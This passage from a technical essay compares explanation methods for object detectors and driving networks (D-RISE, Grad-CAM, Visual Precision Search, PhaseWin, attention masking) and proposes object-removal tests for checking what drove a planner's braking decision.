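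A map can pass this test even if it is completely wrong. Suppose an engineer reversed a perfectly faithful map, so that the least important parts of the image became the hottest. Reversing the maps from both the trained and the random detector would leave the rank correlation between them unchanged, so the reversed map would pass exactly as well as the faithful one.

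## Masking the image to test what the detector used

To test whether a detector used a pedestrian's head, one can cover the head in the image and run the detector again. This is more direct than the randomisation test, which changes the detector but not the image. D-RISE builds its heat maps from thousands of such masking trials. It uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works on any detector.

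### How D-RISE builds a map

To explain one detection, the method in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* goes through these steps:

1. Draw a grid of 16 by 16 cells and switch each cell on or off at random. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset.
2. Black out the parts of the image under the cells that are off, and run the detector on what remains.
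3. Compare every box the detector now proposes with the original detection, and keep the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
4. Repeat with 5,000 masks, multiply each mask by its weight, and add them up.

The similarity between the original detection $t$ and a new box $j$ is

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\times\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|},$$

where $L$ is a box and $P$ its list of class probabilities. The second factor is the cosine of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common. A new box therefore scores highly only if it matches the original in both place and class.

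Suppose the picture has three regions: the pedestrian's head, a van, and the stripes of a crossing. Three masks each leave two of them visible.

| Mask | Visible regions | Box overlap | Class similarity | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Head, van | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Van, stripes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Head, stripes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The head is the hottest region, as it should be, with 0.90 + 0.72 = 1.62. The van gets 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, and the stripes get 0.20 + 0.72 = 0.92.

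Most of the van's 1.10 comes from a mask that also showed the head, so it is not evidence that the van helped. Three masks are too few to separate the van's effect from the head's. With 5,000 masks, each region is visible in about 2,500, and the head is visible in about half of those. The head then raises the totals of all the other regions by about the same amount, and rescaling removes this background level. Some noise remains. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 2,500 masks has a standard error of 0.006, so a region that changes the weight by 0.05 stands out from the noise but one that changes it by 0.005 doesn't.

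The masks are coarse for road scenes. On a 1280 by 720 pixel frame, each cell is 80 by 45 pixels, so a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide disappears along with everything around them. The researchers used a 30 by 30 grid for some maps, but finer masks produce more speckle unless the software runs many more of them. This may partly explain why D-RISE located so few tiny objects in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

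The cosine can also fail to reflect a loss of confidence in Faster R-CNN. Suppose covering the pedestrian's legs raises only the raw score for background. The probability of "person" falls from 0.93 to 0.40, and the probabilities of the other object classes shrink in the same proportion. If $P$ leaves out background, the cosine stays at 1, and the legs appear irrelevant as long as the box does not move. For YOLOv3, D-RISE multiplies the similarity by the new box's objectness score, which could reflect the loss, but D-RISE omits this factor for Faster R-CNN.

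### How it compared with Grad-CAM

The researchers scored D-RISE, Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients on all the detections that YOLOv3 made in the COCO validation photographs:

| Method (YOLOv3) | Pointing game, boxes | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel gradients | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.076 | 0.41 |
| D-RISE | 0.97 | 0.044 | 0.56 |

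D-RISE scored best on every measure, though only slightly better than pixel gradients on deletion. But these scores are for YOLOv3, which suits Grad-CAM poorly. Each channel in YOLOv3's last layer holds one kind of output, such as the "person" score at every position. The gradient of one detection's "person" score is zero in every other channel, so the Grad-CAM map shows only that channel, which is high wherever there is a person. In Faster R-CNN, many channels contribute to each score. The researchers also ran D-RISE on Faster R-CNN but don't report these scores for it.

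The main advantage of masking for Faster R-CNN is that it can find evidence outside the box. When the researchers averaged the D-RISE maps of all detected sinks, they saw heat above the sink. They realised that COCO's labellers hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it anyway. An ODAM map of Faster R-CNN would probably leave the tap dark, because the gradient is zero outside the proposal. Masking changes the pixels themselves, so it captures their effect both on features inside the proposal and on which boxes the first stage proposes.

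Masking is slow. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. The Faster R-CNN figure works out to 34 milliseconds per masked image, whereas Zhao and Chan needed about 2 milliseconds for an ODAM map. The 170 seconds cover every detection in the image, since the software can compare the same masked runs with each of them. That is acceptable for an engineer studying one crash, but an hour of video at 10 frames per second would take 71 days.

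### The planted dots

The most convincing evidence for D-RISE comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answer in advance. In COCO photographs, they added a blue dot to the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box and a yellow dot to the top right corner of every stop sign's, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs.

On test photographs without dots, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs in relative terms, but didn't fall for other classes. The detector had therefore come to rely partly on the dots.

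Next, the researchers moved the dots around in test photographs. When the blue dot was well away from the hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. In another photograph, the yellow dot led the detector to report a blue sign just below a real stop sign as a stop sign too. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, while the map for the real stop sign didn't. When the researchers moved a dot from the corner of a hydrant's box to the inside, the detector drew a narrower box.

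The average map for hydrants also had a hot spot in the top left corner. An engineer who didn't know about the dots could have noticed it and looked for the cause in the training data.

The planted-dot test gives stronger evidence than a map that merely looks sensible. A map that highlights the body of a hydrant might show what the detector used, or the method might highlight whatever is in the box, and the engineer has nothing to check the map against. In the planted-dot test, the researchers had built the association between the dot and hydrants into the training data, so they had reason to expect errors from it before they drew any map. A method that highlights whatever a person would look at should fail this test, because people don't recognise hydrants by a blue dot.

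One of the errors shows how easily people can still misread a map. The detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle while the dot was elsewhere in the picture. The paper's main text attributes the error to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top, but a figure caption attributes it to the dot. Erasing the dot and running the detector again would have shown whether the dot caused the error.

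The experiment is also limited because the researchers show examples and average maps but don't report how often D-RISE found the dot. They didn't run Grad-CAM on the same errors either, and Grad-CAM also found the planted marker in the textbook experiment with a classifier. A small, solid dot is easy to find by masking because covering one or two cells removes it completely, whereas the gap between two parked vans is spread over more of the picture.

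Yamauchi and colleagues ran a similar test with a less favourable result. In 70% of the training images, they placed a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the boxes around objects of every class. They report that the detector learned to use both the object and the marker. For an aeroplane, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the marker, while the team's own patch-based method highlighted both. An engineer using the D-RISE map would have found the fault but might have wrongly concluded that the detector ignored the aeroplane.

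### Examining an object the detector missed

D-RISE can be used even when the detector missed an object. An engineer can draw a box around a missed pedestrian, set the probability of "person" to 1, and use this invented detection as the target $t$. The map then shows which regions, when left unmasked, made the detector's proposals more similar to $t$.

In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the heat map highlighted its straps. The researchers suggest that the detector had picked up useful features but lost the backpack at a later step, such as duplicate removal. A map that highlighted nothing relevant could mean that the detector never learned the necessary features. These faults need different repairs, because changing the duplicate-removal threshold won't help a detector that can't recognise backpacks.

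They also claim that gradient methods can't explain a missed object, because there is no output to start from. This is too strong for Faster R-CNN, because a discarded proposal still has a score to explain. Masking works better when there was no such proposal, because covering other parts of the image may cause the first stage to produce one.

When a detector mislabels an object, D-RISE can make one map for the correct label and another for the wrong one. In one case, the difference between the maps suggested that the detector had mistaken a television for a microwave because of the objects around the television.

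### Searching for the regions that restore a detection

D-RISE averages over random masks, so it doesn't directly show how little of the image the detector needs. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) looks for a small set of regions that is enough to restore the detection. It divides the image into about 100 superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour, and adds them to an empty image one at a time.

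Let $c(S)$ be the best match the detector produces when only the patches in $S$ are visible, measured as box overlap times confidence in the class. (Using confidence instead of a cosine avoids the problem with background.) With $V$ as the whole image, the search maximises

$$F(S) = c(S) + 1 - c(V \setminus S).$$

The first term is high for patches that restore the detection on their own, and the rest is high for patches whose removal destroys it. At each step the software tries every remaining patch and keeps the best. For 100 patches, this takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 trials, each requiring two runs of the detector.

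Chen and colleagues argue that $F$ has diminishing returns, so a patch adds less when more patches are already visible. That would guarantee that this step-by-step search reaches at least about 63% of the best possible score. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *PhaseWin* that the argument fails. The formula gives $F(S) + F(V \setminus S) = 2$ for every $S$, so a patch adds as much when it comes first as when it comes last. With diminishing returns, it would then have to add the same amount at every point in between, so patches could not interact. The search can still work well, but it might miss a smaller set of patches, such as a head and a foot that restore the detection only together.

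PhaseWin, published in June 2026, speeds up the same search. In each round, it tries all the remaining patches once, keeps the best, and sets aside those that added much less. It then rechecks only a short list of promising patches and adds the good ones until their gains become too small, when a new round begins. An earlier version, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), reports that both searches traced mistaken detections to the same misleading regions. This agreement supports using the faster search, but it doesn't validate the score that both searches maximise.

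### The scores, detector by detector

Neither team tested Faster R-CNN. The closest substitute is Mask R-CNN, which is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object. Chen and colleagues used a version with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid, and explained only correct, confident detections in COCO photographs:

| Method (Mask R-CNN) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
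| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.211 | 0.266 | 55.5% |
| ODAM | 0.079 | 0.607 | 99.3% |
| D-RISE | 0.081 | 0.676 | 90.0% |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.049 | 0.799 | 99.9% |

ODAM and D-RISE score nearly the same on deletion, but ODAM needs far less computation. Plain Grad-CAM scores much worse than both. It also came last on insertion and deletion for YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD.

PhaseWin isn't in that comparison. Its detection results cover two newer models, Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in text, and Florence-2. For Grounding DINO, the two papers together cover correct detections, mislabeled objects, and missed objects on COCO. The "recovered" column gives the share of missed objects that the detector found, with the right label and enough confidence, at some point as the software restored regions in the map's order.

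| Method (Grounding DINO) | Insertion, correct | Insertion, wrong label | Insertion, missed | Missed objects recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.109 | 0.076 | 16.4% |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 13.8% |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.217 | 0.154 | 26.9% |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.546 | 0.336 | 0.210 | 41.3% |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 0.514 | 0.302 | 0.216 | 44.4% |

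ODAM's advantage over Grad-CAM almost disappears when the detector makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues say gradient methods do poorly on this model because it mixes text and image features, so Faster R-CNN might behave differently.

The last column, the most interesting one for road safety, shows that in over 40% of cases the detector could find an object it had missed once part of the picture was hidden. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian between the vans but finds them when the software covers a poster on one van. The poster is then a plausible cause, and an engineer can test it by photographing the scene without the poster. This test is necessary because a search that tries thousands of masked pictures may find one that raises the score by accident.

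For a correct detection, Visual Precision Search took 10,100 runs of Grounding DINO, and PhaseWin took about 2,850, or 537 with only 50 patches. At 34 milliseconds per run, these runs would take nearly 6 minutes, 97 seconds and 18 seconds. However, each search explains a single object, while the 5,000 runs of D-RISE cover the whole image. For a street with 30 detections, even PhaseWin with 50 patches would take about 9 minutes, compared with less than 3 for D-RISE. The savings also depend on the model. On Florence-2, PhaseWin with 50 patches needed 2,184 runs, compared with 2,548 for the full search.

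### Masked pictures are unlike real ones

The unnatural images that can distort deletion and insertion scores can also distort maps made by masking. *EvalAttAI* points out that models aren't trained to interpret missing pixels. If a black patch on the road looks like a car's shadow, the patch may raise the "car" score. Superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so blacking out a leg can leave a leg-shaped silhouette, and the detector may still find the pedestrian.

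*Poly-CAM* (2022) concludes from this problem that looking at the map remains the gold standard. This seems like the wrong solution, because a person looking at a map can judge only whether it is plausible.

The fill colour also matters. Filling a black car at night with black changes little, so the car may seem unimportant, while grey would remove it. Researchers have not agreed on a fill. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses grey for deletion and blur for insertion, while *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for both. Chen and colleagues set removed patches to zero, which is black in a raw image but an average colour in a normalised one. An engineer could make each map with two or three fills and rely only on the regions that stay hot in all of them.

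When an image contains more than one person, a deletion test that tracks only the class can keep a high score after the most important pixels of one person are covered, because the detector still finds another. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an image of two people in a workshop. Its version of the test counts only boxes that overlap the original by more than a set amount.

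D-RISE has no such cut-off. If masking removes one pedestrian and the box of the person beside them overlaps the original box by 0.4, the mask still gets a weight of about 0.4, and some heat goes to the neighbour. This could help explain why the hottest point of D-RISE's maps was almost never on the right person in Zhao and Chan's crowd photographs.

### Grading a method on the score it maximises

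Visual Precision Search chooses patches that raise $c(S)$, and the insertion test measures $c(S)$ as those patches appear. The method would therefore do well on this test even if the scores of masked images revealed little about how the detector handles whole ones. Gu and colleagues describe search methods as closely aligned with insertion and deletion tests. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) predicted that its own, earlier masking method would score best on insertion because it alters the image in much the same way as the test does. D-RISE also has this advantage in its own paper, which scored all the maps with the same similarity measure that D-RISE uses to weight its masks.

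Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of the effect. They ran their search on Grounding DINO with each part of $F$ alone:

| What the search maximised | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring the detection | 0.080 | 0.537 |
| Destroying it by removal | 0.038 | 0.363 |
| Both | 0.038 | 0.546 |

Each part mainly improved the score on the test that measures the same thing. A search for patches that restore the detection did worse on deletion than ODAM, which doesn't maximise either score and got 0.052 on the same model.

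The results still show when a few patches are enough to bring back a detection, at least in masked pictures. They are weaker evidence that Visual Precision Search describes the detector's normal behaviour better than ODAM does. A test with a planted cause would be fairer because the right answer wouldn't depend on any masking score, but nobody seems to have published one for Visual Precision Search or PhaseWin.

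Masking does not always score best on deletion and insertion tests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with *RISE*, which uses random masks, on 200 photographs of defective products. With a ResNet-18 classifier, RISE did much worse on deletion, scoring 0.886 to Grad-CAM's 0.413 (lower is better), but did better on insertion, scoring 0.905 to 0.846. With a small vision transformer, RISE did better on deletion and worse on insertion than the transformer's attention maps.

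## From detected objects to driving actions

Masking can show what a detector used to find a pedestrian, but not whether finding the pedestrian made the car brake. Some networks output the driving action itself, so an engineer can run Grad-CAM or a masking test on the score for "stop" instead of the score for "person".

### A network that predicts actions and reasons

In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built a network on top of Faster R-CNN that predicts driving actions from detected objects. To train it, they made the BDD-OIA dataset from 22,924 five-second street clips, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles.

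Online workers marked which of four actions each scene allowed: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning or changing lanes to the left, and turning or changing lanes to the right. They also chose reasons from a list of 21, such as a green light, a person in the way or a solid line on the left. A scene can allow several actions, so the network predicts which ones are allowed, and something else has to choose between them.

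Xu and colleagues preferred these labels to records of what drivers did, because drivers mostly go straight or stop. Of 11,236 training images with a recorded choice, only 111 showed the driver moving left and 94 showed the driver moving right.

The network uses only the last frame of each clip. A Faster R-CNN, trained on driving images and then frozen, extracts features from that frame. A small global module compresses the backbone's 2,048 channels to 256 and shrinks the grid to 7 by 7, producing a rough summary of the scene. The network joins this summary to the 7-by-7 features of each proposal.

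A selector then scores every proposal and keeps the ten highest. Xu and colleagues call these action-inducing objects, meaning objects whose behaviour could change what the car should do. Pedestrians on the crossing count, but usually not those on the pavement. The annotators didn't mark these objects, so the selector has to learn which ones qualify from the action and reason labels.

Three fully connected layers turn the selected features into four action scores and 21 reason scores. Training minimises

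$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the network finds, and 1 is perfect.

| Weight on reasons | All actions | Stop or slow down | Left | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (actions only) | 0.675 | 0.758 | 0.419 | – |
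| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.422 |
| Reasons only | – | – | – | 0.418 |

Learning the reasons made the actions more accurate, mainly for moves to the left, which have fewer examples than stopping.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the selector's choices with ten random proposals, the action score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. Without any object features, the action score was 0.704 and the reason score was 0.419, almost the same as the full network's reason score of 0.422. A reason such as "obstacle: person" may therefore be based on the overall appearance of a busy crossing rather than on the person.

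### What a map of the "stop" score would show

In the overtaking example, a heat map of a detected lorry left out how much the steering depended on that lorry. A map of the "stop" score includes this dependence, because the gradient runs all the way from the action back to the image features. Write $u$ for the raw "stop" score, $g$ for the scene summary and $f_n$ for the features of selected object $n$. With the selection fixed,

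$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial g}\frac{\partial g}{\partial A} + \sum_{n}\frac{\partial u}{\partial f_n}\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial A}.$$

Suppose the detector gives a "person" score of 0.95 to two pedestrians, one on the crossing and one on the pavement. Their "person" maps could look equally convincing. If only the pedestrian on the crossing raises the "stop" score, a faithful "stop" map should not highlight the one on the pavement. The "stop" map could also highlight a solid line or a blocked lane, which has no box, because the scene summary covers the whole image.

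A "car" heat map would explain the detector's class score, but this network's action layers receive the features of each proposal, not its label or class score. If the detector's last layer mislabeled a van as a bus, the "stop" score would stay the same.

Because Grad-CAM averages gradients across the feature map, a heat map for "stop" could still highlight the wrong car. No gradient passes through the ranking of proposals, so the map wouldn't show why the selector dropped the eleventh-ranked object. When the scene allows both stopping and moving forward, the map can't explain why the car chose to stop.

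Xu and colleagues illustrate their network with averages of its feature channels, which would look the same whether the action being explained was "stop" or "left". In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) apply Grad-CAM to a later network for the same dataset, but they explain an equal mix of the action and reason scores.

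This mixture can mislead. Suppose a pedestrian's features add 4 to the reason "obstacle: person" and nothing to "stop", while a red light adds 2 to "stop" and nothing to the reason. The mixed map gives the pedestrian 2 and the light 1. An engineer would think the pedestrian was the main cause of the stop, even though the pedestrian had no effect on it. Two separate maps would avoid this and need only one more backward pass.

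### Are the predicted reasons causes?

Xu's network predicts actions and reasons side by side from the same layers, and it learns to match its reasons to what people wrote. The predicted reasons don't cause the actions, since deleting the 21 reason outputs after training would leave every action unchanged.

Training on the reasons changed the shared features, and the actions improved. But this doesn't show that the reason given for a particular scene matches whatever raised the "stop" score in that scene.

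Hosseini Azad and colleagues feed the action probabilities into the part of their network that predicts reasons, so that it explains a decision already made. The predicted reasons match the labels better than Xu's, with an F1 score of 0.551. The score rose to 0.607 when they trained only the reason part and supplied the correct actions. However, a reason computed from the action can't have caused it. "Red light" is also a fair guess whenever the action is "stop", whatever the image shows.

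Learning reasons also didn't help this network predict actions much. The overall action score was 0.713 without reasons and 0.710 when actions and reasons were weighted equally, so the large gain that Xu and colleagues found may depend on network design.

Some of the network's outputs contradict each other. In one scene, it correctly allowed a right turn but gave the reason "no lane on the right", which is a reason against turning. In another, it correctly reported an obstacle on the left, which the Grad-CAM map highlighted, but still allowed a left turn. In the second scene, an engineer who saw only the map and the reason would probably expect the car to stay out of the left lane.

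Hosseini Azad and colleagues also report a joint F1 score of 0.487, which counts only a correct action paired with a correct, relevant reason as a success. They interpret this as the model making the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases. I think this overstates the result, because an F1 score isn't a share of cases and a "right" reason here is only one that matches the label.

A designer can make the reasons cause the action by having a network predict the reasons and then applying fixed rules to them, such as stopping when a pedestrian is on the road. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested such a system on BDD-OIA in *Right for the Right Reasons*. When it learned from the action labels alone, its F1 score for the reasons was only 0.08.

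The rules can give the right action even when the reasons are wrong. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), such systems commonly confuse pedestrians with red lights, because both mean stop. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a simplified case in which the system outputs "pedestrian" whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and it stops correctly every time. The "pedestrian" label does cause the stop, but it is wrong when only a red light is present.

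Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled the reasons in 126 images and had the system compare new images with these examples. The score doubled to 0.16, though the reported spread was 0.15.

The same problem affects newer driving models that write out their reasoning before they output a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo, on 200 scenes before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The further training often brought the model's path closer to the recorded driver's even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

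They suggest testing an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the model changes lane and gives a fallen tree as the reason, it should continue straight once someone edits the tree out of the image. Another test is to overwrite the model's written decision. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right" and the path still goes straight, the path didn't depend on the text.

### Masking what a steering network attends to

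In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested heat maps in a similar way on a network that steers directly from video. The network divides each frame into a 10-by-20 grid of features and computes an attention weight for each cell, with the 200 weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the features by these weights before it predicts how sharply to turn, so the attention map, unlike a Grad-CAM map, is part of the calculation.

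Kim and Canny then checked each highlighted area:

1. Scatter 500 points over the frame, with more points where the attention is high.
2. Group points that lie close together, and draw an outline around each group.
3. Black out the pixels inside one outline and run the network again.
4. Keep the area in the map only if the steering prediction gets worse.

In a set of driving videos from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the highlighted areas had no effect on the steering, compared with 58% in a smaller set of motorway videos from a Hyundai research centre. So more than half of the areas a viewer would have taken for an explanation seemed to have no effect, even though the attention weights were part of the calculation.

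Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out everything that might matter so that later layers can process it. For example, the network attends to bushes where road signs often stand, so the attention map highlights the bushes even if later layers ignore them.

The true share of irrelevant areas may be lower, because the areas were masked one at a time. If the lane markings on the left and right give the same information, the network can steer by either. Masking only one would then have no effect, so both would disappear from the map, even though masking them together might send the car off the road.

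They also measured the error against the recorded driver's steering instead of measuring how much the network's output changed. If masking a shadow moved the predicted angle from 2 degrees too far left to 2 degrees too far right, the error would stay the same, and the shadow would count as irrelevant even though masking it changed the angle by 4 degrees.

Grad-CAM on a steering network would also need a masking check, and a single map shows only the evidence for steering in one direction. On a straight road, a kerb on the left may push the predicted angle to the right while a kerb on the right pushes it to the left. If positive angles mean right, Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only the left kerb. An engineer needs a second map with the sign flipped to see that the right kerb also contributes to driving straight.

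### Comparing explanation methods for driving networks

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, used 500 two-frame clips to compare Grad-CAM with three other methods on networks that predict whether a car can accelerate, steer left or steer right. Two of these methods, pixel gradients and integrated gradients, score individual pixels. The third, object masking, covers one object's box at a time and measures how much the predicted actions change.

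A deletion test measured faithfulness by tracking how similar the predicted actions stayed to the original ones as the masked share of the image grew from 1% to 60%. The table gives the area under this similarity curve (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-18 with memory | ResNet-50 with memory | 3D ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 47.30 | 38.64 |
| Pixel gradients | 44.27 | 46.37 | 39.37 |
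| Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 42.18 | 38.97 |
| Object masking | 30.94 | 40.01 | 33.41 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that object masking is the most faithful method. But they acknowledge that it ranks objects by almost the same measure the test uses, which gives it the same kind of advantage that search methods have on insertion tests for detectors. The comparison among the three gradient methods is fairer. Grad-CAM was narrowly the best of them on one network, the worst on another, and far behind integrated gradients on the third.

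The comparison doesn't include masking in a random order, so it's hard to judge how good a score of 41 is. Covering nearly half of a road scene would probably change the predicted actions whichever part was covered.

Five people with driving licences also rated how convincing the maps were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Object masking averaged between 3.52 and 4.20 on the three networks, and Grad-CAM between 2.91 and 3.25. Zhang and colleagues suggest that object masking has a built-in advantage here too. Covering a large object changes more of the image, so the method tends to mark large objects as important. These are usually the nearby objects that people expect to matter.

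Editing the scene can reveal an unexpected fault. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) reports an experiment with a network that predicted whether a car could turn right. Obstacles on the left also affected its answer, which was a hidden flaw. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations noticed the flaw, but 13 of the 20 who saw images edited to reverse the network's answer did.

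Neither group saw heat maps, so the result doesn't show that edited images are better than Grad-CAM. But the people who saw edited images also predicted the network's answers better, at 70% compared with 52% in the other group. In the driving experiment by Qi and colleagues, adding heat maps made no significant difference to people's predictions of a detector's mistakes.

### Do current vehicles still have a separate detector?

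Nobody seems to have published a count of how many cars on the road use a separate camera detector. Recent evidence is mostly about research systems, where the trend is towards a single network. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe separate perception, prediction and planning as the conventional design, but report that networks that turn sensor data into a path are increasingly common and have the best results on benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which uses recorded drives.

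Researchers still use separate detectors, though. AVL's 2025 system includes Faster R-CNN, and *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes its image features for BDD-OIA from Fast R-CNN. Mixed designs also exist, where one network plans the path and has extra outputs for things like road layout or likely collisions.

When a separate detector gives the planner a list of objects, Grad-CAM can explain why an object is on the list, but the engineer then has to test the planner to find out how that object affected the driving decision. If one network outputs both boxes and a path, a map for a box may explain an output that the path doesn't depend on, so the engineer should take the gradient from the chosen path's score instead. If the driving network outputs no boxes, a map from Faster R-CNN run on the same video would explain a different network, even if the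 map looked sensible.

A heat map of the path's score can still leave out a lot. Motzkus and Bernhard argue that heat maps show where a network responds but not what it has learned, and that they highlight only the most prominent influence. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that separates features into distinct patterns, to two driving networks. In one of them, a pattern for a car ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights, perhaps because cars often stop at red lights. A heat map that highlighted the car ahead would look reasonable but would not show that the pattern also affected the traffic-light score.

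They also removed the rear camera's images from the other network's input. Its patterns didn't change, and they found no measurable gradient reaching that camera. A separate detector might find a fast car behind the vehicle and produce a neat heat map of it, but the network would choose its path without using that image.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off patterns linked to errors, and scores such as collision avoidance improved. This is better evidence about causes than a heat map, because they changed something inside the network and the driving changed.

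### Removing an object from the planner's input

In a car with separate modules, the engineer can run the planner again without one of the objects, as in the example of the lorry and the white car. For a recorded drive, the test could look like this:

```
L = object list sent to the planner, including the last few seconds
p = path and speed the planner chooses for L
run the planner on L a few more times to see how much p varies
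for each object n in L:
    delete n from the whole recording, not only the last moment
    q = path and speed the planner chooses without n
    compare q with p
```

The engineer also has to delete the object from the earlier seconds, because a planner with memory might otherwise keep reacting to it.

Suppose the car brakes as a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans, while another car is slowing down further ahead. The planner might respond as follows:

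| Object list | Planned braking |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 6 m/s² |
| Without the pedestrian | 3 m/s² |
| Without the slowing car | 6 m/s² |
| Without either | 0 m/s² |

The autonomous car would have braked moderately for the slowing car alone, and the pedestrian made it brake harder. If the engineer removes only the slowing car, the autonomous car still brakes just as hard for the pedestrian, so the slowing car looks irrelevant. The engineer should therefore also remove objects in pairs. A scene with 30 objects has 435 pairs, which is manageable for a planner that works from a short list of objects.

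Deleting an object can also leave an unrealistic scene. If a lorry disappears but the cars queuing behind it remain, the planner may react to a situation that was absent from its training data. Moving the lorry to a lay-by might be a better test. If deleting and moving it have the same effect, the result is more reliable.

A Grad-CAM map becomes useful once the test shows that the pedestrian affected the braking. If the map highlights the head and shoulders, the engineer can cover them in the video, run the detector again and send the new list of objects to the planner. Suppose the pedestrian disappears from the list and the braking falls to 3 m/s², while covering a patch of the van the same size changes nothing. Then the detection depended on the head and shoulders, and the car braked harder because of them.
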